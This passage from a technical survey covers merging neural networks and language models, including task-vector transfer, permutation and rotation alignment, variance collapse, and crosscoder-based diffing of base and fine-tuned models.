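With the transferred update, the new base followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own fine-tuned version. In competition mathematics, it only reached about the level of Llama 3.0 Instruct, which scored 28.8%. The reverse transfer, from 3.1 to the older base, raised the older base's math score from 17.3% to 44.7%. The same method also transferred the effects of language-specific training between the two Instruct versions. An update from Turkish fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's score on a Turkish knowledge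 test from 27.7% to 43.2%, although a similar update for Sinhala brought no gain.

Lin and colleagues more than doubled one of Llama 3.1's scores by adding an unaligned update from Llama 3.0, which strongly suggests that the weights of both bases go back to one checkpoint. If Llama 3.1 had begun from new random weights, its units would be in a different order, so the 3.0 update would have changed the wrong ones and should have done little good, like the random vectors that Ilharco and colleagues tried. Lin and colleagues describe the source and target only as versions trained on the same or similar data, which is not enough to establish shared ancestry.

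To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B. Three came from the main stage of pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The other two came from a second stage on higher-quality and more specialized text, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each update to the other checkpoints. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K.

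| Update taken from | Added to 300K | Added to 600K | Added to 929K | Added to stage 2, 6K | Added to stage 2, 12K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| 300K | | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| 600K | 19.0 | | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| 929K | 14.3 | 25.0 | | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, 6K | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | | 77.1 |
| Stage 2, 12K | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | |
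| Its own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

All five checkpoints come from one training run, yet some transfers did great damage. The update from the 300,000-step checkpoint cut the last checkpoint's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. Between the two second-stage checkpoints, a transferred update could work better than the target's own fine-tuning. The number of training steps between checkpoints doesn't explain this pattern. Updates still helped when transferred between the first and third checkpoints, which are 629,000 steps apart, but the first 6,000 steps of the second stage were enough to make most transfers between the stages useless or harmful.

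Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models lie in a linearly connected region. The scores fit this conclusion, but they may also reflect each checkpoint's existing ability. The second-stage checkpoints were already good at school mathematics, and an update that improved a much weaker model's mathematics may have been wrong for them. The damage was also easy to repair with further fine-tuning, after which the model that had fallen to 19.6% reached 78.6%, higher than the same checkpoint reached with fine-tuning alone.

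### Where merging stops working within a lineage

Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can be enough to create a loss barrier between models from one base. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between CLIP models mainly when they had fine-tuned them at high rates. Two models trained at a rate of 0.00003 lay in one basin, a region where the loss stays low along the straight lines between its points. Models trained at 0.0001 ended far from the base, and the greedy recipe often rejected them. Ilharco and colleagues found that higher rates reduced the accuracy of merged models faster than that of the separate ones. They also found that long fine-tuning did little to improve merging, as the accuracy of a model merged from two image-task models levelled off after a few hundred steps.

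Models that share a base can also end up in separate basins after ordinary fine-tuning. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied models fine-tuned from one BERT on language tasks such as recognizing paraphrases. The models fell into a few basins, and those in the same basin tended to generalize in the same way to unfamiliar kinds of text. Juneja and colleagues then searched for a reordering of the neurons that would line the models up better, but the algorithm left every neuron in place. The barriers between these models therefore probably came from different solutions to the task, not from differences in neuron order.

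Continued pretraining changes a model much more than fine-tuning usually does. Yu and colleagues cite a typical shift of at most 0.002 per weight for fine-tuning. They merged Qwen1.5-Chat, an ordinary fine-tuned model, with Sailor, which other developers made from the same base through extensive further pretraining on Southeast Asian languages. On tests in those languages, the 14-billion-parameter Sailor averaged 59.9 and the chat model averaged 53.7. The merged model averaged 40.7 with task arithmetic and 27.6 with TIES.

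Much of TIES's failure comes from trimming. Yu and colleagues removed parts of the smaller Sailor-7B's task vector without merging, and tested the resulting model on Vietnamese questions. The full model answered 53.8% exactly right. Removing the smallest half of its changes lowered the score to 49.2%, and removing the smallest 80%, the usual setting for TIES, lowered it to 13.8%. Random removal, as in DARE, was worse. The score fell to 5.9% when only 30% of the changes were dropped, whereas ordinary fine-tuned models can lose about 90% of theirs with little harm.

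The average for task arithmetic also combines very different results. On an Indonesian multiple-choice reading test, the merged 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.3, higher than Sailor's 47.7 and the chat model's 51.0. On Thai questions that required it to produce an answer, it got 8.5% exactly right, compared with 49.4% for Sailor. Sailor and the chat model probably still shared most of their coordinates, because a mismatch should have ruined the multiple-choice results as well.

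Yu and colleagues propose WIDEN, a method that merges models without realigning them. It measures how far the length and direction of each column in a weight matrix have moved from the base, ranks the columns within each model, and gives full weight to the changes that rank high. Because it ranks each model's columns separately, Sailor's larger changes don't automatically count for more. The merged model averaged 59.7 on the Southeast Asian tests and 66.8 on a set of general tests. The first score is far better than task arithmetic's, but the unmodified Qwen1.5 base scored 59.1 and 66.7, so merging added little overall.

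Some descendants can't be averaged without extra work because their weights no longer correspond one to one. Adding tokens to the vocabulary makes the table of token vectors longer. Replacing the vocabulary with another of the same size keeps the table's shape, but the same row may now belong to a different token, and averaging would mix the two. Pruning whole units shifts the positions of the remaining ones, and expansion adds units with no counterpart. Anyone who knows which rows or units correspond can merge just those. Similarly, Ilharco and colleagues suggest merging only the weights that models have in common when some have added parts. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the need for matching shapes by describing each task through its effects on a shared set of test inputs.

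### What a merge shows about hidden states

A successful merge shows that the weights of two models are aligned well enough to average. It doesn't show that one model can read the other's hidden states without loss, because neither model receives hidden states from the other. The averaged model reads only the hidden states it produces itself.

Averaging weights is also less sensitive to differences between models than passing a hidden state from one to the other, so a difference that is harmless in a merge can matter in a latent message. Take a network with one hidden unit, where model A multiplies by 1 before the unit and by 1 after it. Model B multiplies by 1.1 and then by 1/1.1, so both models return the input unchanged. The averaged network multiplies by 1.05 and then by about 0.955, so its output is only 0.2% too high. But if model B continues from model A's hidden state, the output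 is 9% too low. In general, when the two scales differ by a small fraction ε, the error is about ε²/4 from averaging and about ε from passing the state.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) links merged weights to hidden states more directly. When two task vectors are added to a base model, the resulting model's hidden states are approximately the sum of those in two models that each have one of the task vectors. This is good evidence that the two models share coordinates, since adding vectors from unrelated coordinate systems would give a meaningless result. Their hidden states can still differ, because each can contain something that its own task requires and the other model lacks.

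Neyshabur and colleagues compared fine-tuned copies of ResNet-50 using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from zero to one that isn't affected by rotations. Two copies fine-tuned on chest x-rays scored 0.82 in the first block of layers and only 0.16 in the last, even though there was no barrier between copies fine-tuned on that task.

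## Merging models trained from different starting points

Averaging two networks that began from different random weights rarely produces one that works. Qu and Horvath (2024) note in *Vanishing Feature* that the result often does no better than random guessing. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues proposed that averaging fails because the networks order their neurons differently. As Ainsworth and colleagues state the conjecture, most solutions that stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method) finds belong to a set in which reordering neurons can remove the loss barrier between any two members. If so, most independently trained networks lie in one basin once their neurons are reordered, and a shared base model only removes the need to find the right order.

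The conjecture is hard to refute because nobody can try all the orderings, so a failed search proves little. The successful experiments also don't establish it. Sharma and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that they had aligned only two networks at a time, whereas a single basin requires one reordering of each network that works for every pair. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training didn't produce these solutions, so they don't refute the conjecture, but they show that it can't follow from the architecture alone.

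### Matching neurons by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues' main method, weight matching, looks for the reordering of network B that brings its weights closest to network A's. Two units probably do the same job if their incoming weights are similar and their outgoing weights are similar too. For unit i in a layer of A and unit j in the same layer of B, the score is therefore

S(i, j) = in_A(i) · in_B(j) + out_A(i) · out_B(j)

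where "in" and "out" stand for a unit's lists of incoming and outgoing weights. The algorithm then pairs every unit in A with a different unit in B so that the total score is as high as possible. This is the assignment problem, the same problem as giving each worker a different job, and fast exact methods exist for it. Suppose a layer has three units with these scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
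| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Taking the best single match first pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.8. The best assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.3.

The best ordering for each layer depends on the orderings of its neighbors, because reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's incoming weights. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orderings for all layers at once is NP-hard in networks with more than two layers, so no fast exact method is likely to exist. Their algorithm instead solves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no ordering changes. It takes seconds to minutes and needs no data, but it may not find the best orderings. They also tried pairing units that respond similarly to the same inputs,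 and a much slower method that trains the orderings to lower the averaged network's loss.

All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks that classify handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to remove the barrier between two ResNet-20 networks, but only when the networks were much wider than the standard design. On the much larger ImageNet, alignment cut the barrier by 67%. The researchers suspect that wider networks would remove the rest of the barrier, and that narrow networks may match through linear relationships more general than a permutation.

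Normalization also mattered. Theus and colleagues point out that the ResNets with no barrier used LayerNorm instead of the usual batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales each unit with a mean and variance recorded during training, and these values no longer fit the network's activations after averaging.

### Variance collapse

Even after the best available reordering, the activations of an averaged network tend to shrink from layer to layer. Let a_A and a_B be the two networks' activations in one layer, and W_A and W_B the weights that read them in the next. If the averaged network's activations are roughly the mean of a_A and a_B, the next layer computes

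½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A)

In the last two terms, one network's weights are applied to the other's activations. If the networks are identical and perfectly matched, all four terms are equal and the result has its full size. If they are poorly matched, the last two terms can come close to zero, which leaves half the average of the two networks' own results. If those terms vanish at every layer, the signal after eight layers is 1/128 of its full size.

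Jordan and colleagues identified the problem in 2022 and named it variance collapse, because a unit's activation in the merged network hardly varies between inputs. Qu and Horvath examined it in averaged eight-layer networks without activation functions. The input-dependent part of the signal shrank towards zero, while the part from the biases grew until it dominated the last layers. Because the biases contribute the same signal for every input, the network then gives nearly the same output for every image.

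Jordan and colleagues' remedy, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit x in the merged network:

x_new = (x − μ_merged) / σ_merged × σ_average + μ_average

Here μ_merged and σ_merged are the unit's mean and standard deviation in the merged network, and μ_average and σ_average are the averages of the same statistics in the two original networks. REPAIR needs some sample inputs but no further training. It restores the size of the signal, but it can't separate two unrelated features that averaging has mixed in one unit. Qu and Horvath report that a performance gap often remains. They narrowed it by taking more care to preserve the features in the early layers. With this change, merged VGG16 networks outperformed the originals on CIFAR-10 without further training.

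### Experts from two pretrained models

In these experiments, both networks had learned the same task. Sharma and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the networks have different skills as well as different origins. They trained two VGG16 networks independently on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them into experts on up to 12 image tasks, with half the experts coming from each network. They used weight matching to align the second pretrained network with the first, and applied the same reordering to every expert made from the second network. They then averaged the two aligned pretrained networks and used the result in place of a common base to merge the experts with standard methods such as task arithmetic.

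The table compares these merges with merges of VGG16 experts that came from a single pretrained network. Each figure is the merged network's accuracy as a percentage of the separate experts' accuracy, averaged over the tasks.

| Method and number of tasks | One base | Two bases, aligned | One base, corrected | Two bases, aligned and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, 4 | 73.0 | 45.8 | 91.0 | 85.9 |
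| Task arithmetic, 8 | 59.7 | 36.2 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| Task arithmetic, 12 | 55.4 | 30.2 | 76.9 | 70.2 |
| TIES, 4 | 76.5 | 9.7 | 91.4 | 42.4 |
| Task arithmetic with masks, 4 | 95.8 | 58.4 | 97.4 | 92.9 |
| Task arithmetic with masks, 12 | 89.8 | 42.4 | 92.1 | 88.2 |

With permutation alone, task arithmetic scored 24 to 27 points lower on two bases than on one. Retraining the final classification layer helped only a little, so most of the damage was in the earlier layers. REPAIR raised the score of simple averaging from 43.4% to 55.7% with four tasks but lowered it from 29.8% to 6.8% with twelve, probably because one set of statistics can't suit so many kinds of image.

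Sharma and colleagues therefore gave each task its own correction. Their method, task-specific activation correction (TACT), rescales and shifts the merged network's activations so that, on images from a given task, their mean and variance match those in that task's expert. With four tasks, it raised the score on the worst task from 18.8% to 77.9% under task arithmetic. It also improved merges of experts from a single base, but by less, so the gap between one base and two shrank to three to seven points. With TIES, however, the gap on four tasks was still 49 points after correction.

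This is a substantial recovery, but the corrected network is no longer quite a single model. Its user has to know which task an image belongs to in order to choose the right correction and the right expert's classification layer. The masks in the last two rows, which select the merged weights that matter for each task, are also task-specific. Good merges of models trained from the same base rely less on such task-specific parts.

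Models that share a base can also merge poorly. Sharma and colleagues merged experts fine-tuned from the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. When the base was pretrained on 14 million images, task arithmetic on 12 tasks kept 89.4% of the experts' accuracy. It kept only 32.5% when the base was pretrained on 1.2 million images, about the same as for the aligned VGG16 experts from two bases. Fine-tuning had moved the experts so far from this weaker base that a barrier separated them from it. The quality of pretraining can therefore matter as much to a merge as a shared base.

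### Merging without a partner for every neuron

Permutation forces every neuron in one network to merge with a neuron in the other. If one network recognizes digits and the other recognizes clothes, many neurons may have no counterpart. ZipIt, a method by Stoica and colleagues, also allows two similar neurons within the same network to merge. This leaves room in the merged network for neurons that have no good match, so the two networks merge only in part.

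Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, go further and try to keep the networks from sharing any computation. They look for the permutation that brings both cross terms in the formula above as close as possible to zero:

W_A a_B = 0 and W_B a_A = 0

Each network's weights then have little effect on the other network's activations, so the two run almost separately inside one set of weights. The final scores are proportional to the sum of the two networks' scores. Averaging still shrinks the signal, but here this changes only the scale of the final scores, not their order, so Ito and colleagues can correct it with a single rescaling at the end. Alternatively, they avoid the shrinkage by adding the two sets of weights instead of averaging them.

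On CIFAR-10, two standard-width VGG-11 networks had an average accuracy of 86.7%. Merging them by plain averaging gave a network with 60.9% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for weight matching and 87.1% for the new method. Yamada, Ito and colleagues had earlier shown that very wide networks can be merged this way without reordering, but the VGG-11 had to be sixteen times the usual width. Narrower networks have less room to hold two computations without interference.

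The method also works on networks that have little in common. Ito and colleagues merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. The merged network's scores pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the originals' scores (cosine similarity above 0.99). Its test loss was 1.19, compared with 1.52 for ZipIt and 1.54 for weight matching. They also trained two wide ResNet-20 networks on different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes. The merged network classified 83.3% of the images correctly, compared with 79.5% for averaging the two originals' outputs. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in all the tests with different training data.

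These results weaken the link between merging and shared coordinates. A successful merge by weight matching suggests that two networks have corresponding neurons, while one by reciprocal orthogonality suggests only that the networks can be combined without interfering with each other. Reciprocal orthogonality may also be another reason width helped Ainsworth and colleagues, since wide networks have more room for poorly matched neurons. Ito and colleagues have so far tested the method only on image classifiers, none of them transformers.

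### Aligning transformers

Verma and Elbayad (*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, 2024) applied permutation to BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. They took five BERT-base models, which other researchers had each pretrained from different random weights, and merged all ten pairs.

Attention heads need two rounds of matching. For every possible pair of heads, Verma and Elbayad first found the best pairing of the units inside them, based on how strongly the units' activations correlated on the same text. They then used the resulting scores to match heads between the two models. Aligning the attention heads and reordering the feed-forward layers lowered the loss barrier to 3.71, compared with 4.31 when only the feed-forward layers were reordered before averaging. Aligning both also cut the halfway model's perplexity, a measure of how badly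 it predicts words, almost sevenfold compared with plain averaging. But even after alignment, the average correlation between matched units was no higher than 0.3.

The residual stream was the main obstacle, since the whole model has to share one reordering of it. When Verma and Elbayad merged only the weights tied to the stream, every reordering they tried raised the barrier above 7, compared with 4.95 when they left the order alone. They therefore didn't reorder the stream when they merged the pretrained models. After they fine-tuned the models on classification tasks, reordering the stream lowered the barriers slightly, so they included it in those merges.

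Theus and colleagues instead allowed the stream to rotate, which normalization permits. They also compared attention heads by the products of their weight matrices, which stay the same when a head's internal coordinates change. They first aligned the weights directly, then trained the alignment to lower the loss of models near the halfway point between the two. This training only chooses among versions of a model that compute the same function, so neither model learns anything new. The table gives the loss barriers for two small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, two on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and two small GPT-2-style language models.

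| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Verma and Elbayad's activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

In the vision transformers, allowing rotations removed the low barrier that otherwise remained. The rotations found by weight matching were large and had no obvious pattern, and training then changed them only slightly. This would be expected if each training run settles on its own orientation of the residual stream, which reordering could not undo.

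A loss barrier of 0.41 remained for the language models. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the merged model's perplexity is about 1.5 times that of the originals, compared with about 40 times for Verma and Elbayad's barrier of 3.71. Training the alignment took a twentieth as many passes over the data as training the language models, so it requires much less compute than starting again. Theus and colleagues also aligned vision transformers of different widths by letting the rotation map the narrower stream into the wider one, but loss rose near the smaller model and stayed low only for mixtures close to the larger one.

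### Whether alignment can replace shared ancestry

For simple networks and very wide convolutional ones that learned the same task, alignment can make separately trained models as compatible as models with shared ancestry. It can do the same for small vision transformers if it includes rotations. In convolutional networks of ordinary width, matching neurons recovers only part of that compatibility, although two standard-width VGG-11 networks lost no accuracy when Ito and colleagues merged them in a way that kept their computations separate. The VGG16 experts from two bases needed a separate correction for each task, and even then their merges scored lower than those from one base. In language models, alignment has not yet removed the barrier between models, even at a small scale. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) states that linear connectivity often appears once symmetries are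 taken into account. This is a fair summary of the networks tested so far, but most of them are small.

The language models that Theus and colleagues merged had six layers and about 45 million parameters, compared with about 110 million parameters for BERT-base. Researchers who merge today's large models mostly choose ones that share a starting point. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, covers only models from a common base, because models from different bases would need their neurons aligned.

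Partial merges have involved models with at least seven billion parameters. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blended weights from larger models into models with one billion parameters using optimal transport, which replaces one-to-one matching with a table of proportions, so that one neuron in the small model can correspond to a mixture of neurons in the large one. The method matches layers in the same way. It then changes only the small model's most active neurons, moving each part of the way towards its counterpart. Moving them 5% to 15% of the way worked best, and larger steps lowered some scores.

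In the clearest case of separate origins, Cui and colleagues blended Qwen2.5-7B into a Llama model tuned for finance. The average score on three tests rose from 0.32 to 0.34, and to 0.35 after further training. Most of their other experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the source and small Llama models as the targets, and these models may share ancestry. In one of these experiments, a Malaysian model's score on humanities questions rose from 42.3% to 46.2%, and to 48.8% with further training. A source with one billion parameters gave 47.7% and one with 32 billion gave 49.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on having a larger source model. These are useful improvements to a model that keeps most of its own weights, but they don't show that two such models could be averaged half and half.

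Another option is to transfer only the effect of fine-tuning from one pretrained model to another. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders a task vector to fit a different pretrained transformer before adding it, which gives a better starting point for further fine-tuning than the original vector does. In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of this type with their own, ARIADNE, which doesn't carry weights across. ARIADNE measures how fine-tuning changed the source model's hidden states, rotates those changes into the target's coordinates, and calculates new weights for the target that produce similar changes.

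Rinaldi and colleagues transferred updates from a CLIP image model to a larger one that averaged 73.9% on eight tasks. Two weight-based methods raised this average to 75.6% and 77.1%, while ARIADNE, which transfers changes in hidden states, raised it to 84.5%. The gain disappeared when a random rotation replaced the fitted one. In a test of following instructions, they transferred an update from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model's score rose from 25.4% to about 32% with either weight-based method and to 43.5% with ARIADNE. In mathematics, going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the weight-based methods lowered the score slightly and ARIADNE raised it by about one point. For these pairs of models, changes in hidden states transferred better than changes in weights.

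## What crosscoders find in a base model and its fine-tuned version

Researchers can also compare two models through the hidden states they produce on the same text. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction ideally stands for one concept, such as French text. In a crosscoder's dictionary, every feature has two directions, one for each model.

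### One code and two decoders

Take a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it. Both read the same text, and for each token the crosscoder takes their hidden states at one layer, h_base and h_chat. For each feature it computes a single activation:

f = relu(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b)

The vectors e_base and e_chat belong to the encoder. The crosscoder then reconstructs both hidden states from the same activations, using a different decoder vector for each model:

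ĥ_base = c_base + Σ f d_base

ĥ_chat = c_chat + Σ f d_chat

The sums run over all features, and c_base and c_chat are constants. Training adjusts all these vectors to minimize

|h_base − ĥ_base|² + |h_chat − ĥ_chat|² + μ Σ f (|d_base| + |d_chat|)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so that only a few are active on any token. The number μ sets the strength of this penalty.

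Because both models share the activation f, a difference between them has to show up in the decoder vectors. If a concept appears only in the chat model, the feature's d_base is useless and the penalty shrinks it to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Δ = ½ (1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|))

A feature's relative norm difference is 0 if only its base-model decoder vector is nonzero, 1 if only its chat-model vector is, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count a feature as base-only up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only at 0.9 or above. A chat-only feature can therefore still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

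Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model, and those exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet. Each exclusive group had only four to five thousand features, most of them hard to interpret. A shared feature's two decoder vectors, one for each model, nearly always pointed the same way, but in a few thousand cases their correlation was low or even negative.

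In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found that exclusive features activated about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models, so an exclusive feature, which helps with only one, has to cover several concepts to be worth including. In their tests on synthetic data, the effect disappeared when the dictionary had far more features than concepts to learn.

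### False exclusive features

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length t to a model's hidden state, and the crosscoder reconstructs a length r of it. The error and the penalty add up to

(t − r)² + μr

This is smallest at r = t − μ/2, or at r = 0 if t is less than μ/2. With μ = 0.6, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a decoder vector that contributes 0.7. If the same concept has strength 0.3 in the base model, its decoder vector there contributes 0, so the feature counts as chat-only even though the base model also represents the concept.

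The second problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones:

f (|d_base| + |d_chat|) = f |d_base| + f |d_chat|

The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature without increasing its training loss. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But 60% of the pairs activated mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

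To detect false exclusive features, the researchers take a feature's chat vector and look for the multiple of it that best fits the base model's hidden states:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ |β f d_chat − h_base|²

The sum runs over tokens. They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's hidden states. In this test, called latent scaling, a ratio β_base/β_chat near zero means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the reconstruction and to the leftover error distinguishes the two problems, because a decoupled concept appears in the base model's reconstruction and a shrunken one appears in its error.

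The remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero values. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps the nk largest values of f(|d_base| + |d_chat|) and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalizes long decoder vectors, so there is no pressure to shrink them. Splitting a concept in two uses two of the nk places instead of one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of the two Gemma models, with 73,728 features and about 100 active at a time.

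| Features in Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Shared features with decoder cosine above 0.9 | 90% | 61% |

The same pattern held for other pairs of models. The next table shows how many features seemed exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were falsely identified as exclusive, meaning their latent-scaling ratio was above 0.6. In the last two rows, both models had already been fine-tuned, and one had further training on medicine or reasoning.

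| Models compared | Exclusive, L1 | False | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model and a further-trained version | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

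Chat tuning adds few new features. In Gemma, the 134 chat-only features are about 0.2% of the dictionary. A looser standard, which requires both latent-scaling ratios to be below 0.4, gives 979 features, or 1.3%. Many have a clear meaning. One activates when the user states something false, another when the user asks about the model's own experiences, and several relate to refusals. About 40% activate mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

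These counts depend partly on the method. BatchTopK selects a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget, but most of the extra chat-only features were decoupled. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, also points out that standard crosscoders identify exclusive features only after training. The zeros for the medical and reasoning models therefore don't mean that the extra training changed nothing. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now activates on different text.

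### Shared features without shared coordinates

A crosscoder can find the same shared features in two models whether or not they use the same coordinates. Suppose someone rotates the chat model's residual stream by a matrix R without changing its outputs, so that every hidden state h_chat becomes Rh_chat. If the crosscoder's chat vectors rotate too, its activations and errors don't change:

(Re_chat) · (Rh_chat) = e_chat · h_chat

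|Rh_chat − Rĥ_chat| = |h_chat − ĥ_chat|

The lengths of the decoder vectors also stay the same, so every feature keeps its Δ and its place in the table. But if R is a random rotation, the cosine similarity between d_base and Rd_chat falls to about zero. A count of shared features is therefore evidence that two models have concepts in common, but showing that they represent those concepts in the same coordinates requires near-identical decoder directions.

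For Gemma, the evidence for common coordinates is strong. Its hidden states are 2,304 numbers long, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. In both crosscoders, most shared features had similarities above 0.9. Latent scaling also supports this. It identified 2,132 false chat-only features by testing for the chat model's own directions in the base model's hidden states, and this test would have found little if the base model used different coordinates.

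The exact percentages are less reliable, since the same two models gave 90% with one crosscoder and 61% with the other. Minder and colleagues also initialized each feature's two decoder vectors to the same values, so some of the alignment could come from this initialization. It is probably not the main cause of the alignment, because the vectors in the L1 crosscoder started at one-twentieth the length of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder but ended up more closely aligned.

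Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, so a vector copied from one model to the other would have a component perpendicular to its counterpart that is 44% of its own length. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a wide spread of cosines in Claude-like models, with a peak near one and a tail that reached negative values. The poorly aligned features often responded to one particular token.

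How much the directions rotate also depends on the type of fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three small instruction-tuned models on human preferences with six different methods. They sorted features by comparing the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors before and after training, and the angle between them. All six methods kept most of the original features. Direct preference optimization rotated more of them, while ORPO tended to weaken them.

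KTO and ORPO kept the most features in common with the original models. On a test of conversation and reasoning, the original Llama 3.2 3B scored 6.33, compared with 6.31 after KTO and 2.12 after ORPO, so a model can evidently share most of its features with its predecessor and still perform badly. The crosscoders in this study forced 6% of features to be shared, so part of the measured sharing comes from their design.

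### Crosscoders for independently trained models

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a crosscoder doesn't require the models to be related or to have hidden states of the same length. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Where the two tokenizers split a word differently, the researchers found the shortest stretches of tokens that covered the same text in both models and matched the last token of each.

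A standard crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance in the two unrelated models' hidden states. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder explained 81.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version, also with about 200 features active at a time. The set-ups differ in other ways, but a crosscoder can reconstruct the hidden states of two unrelated models about as well as those of two related ones.

Few features looked exclusive to Qwen or Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken report the relative norms of the 500 features most biased towards each model. By the cutoff used for Gemma, fewer than 250 of the 131,072 features would count as Qwen-only, and at least 250 as Llama-only. Standard crosscoders favour shared features by construction, whether or not the models are related, so a low number of exclusive features is not a sign of shared ancestry.

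To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. They chose the resulting split of 90% shared and 10% exclusive features, so it doesn't measure how similar the models are. They tested this version on synthetic data with known concepts, applying a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concept vectors. It recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually also produced more false ones.

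One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

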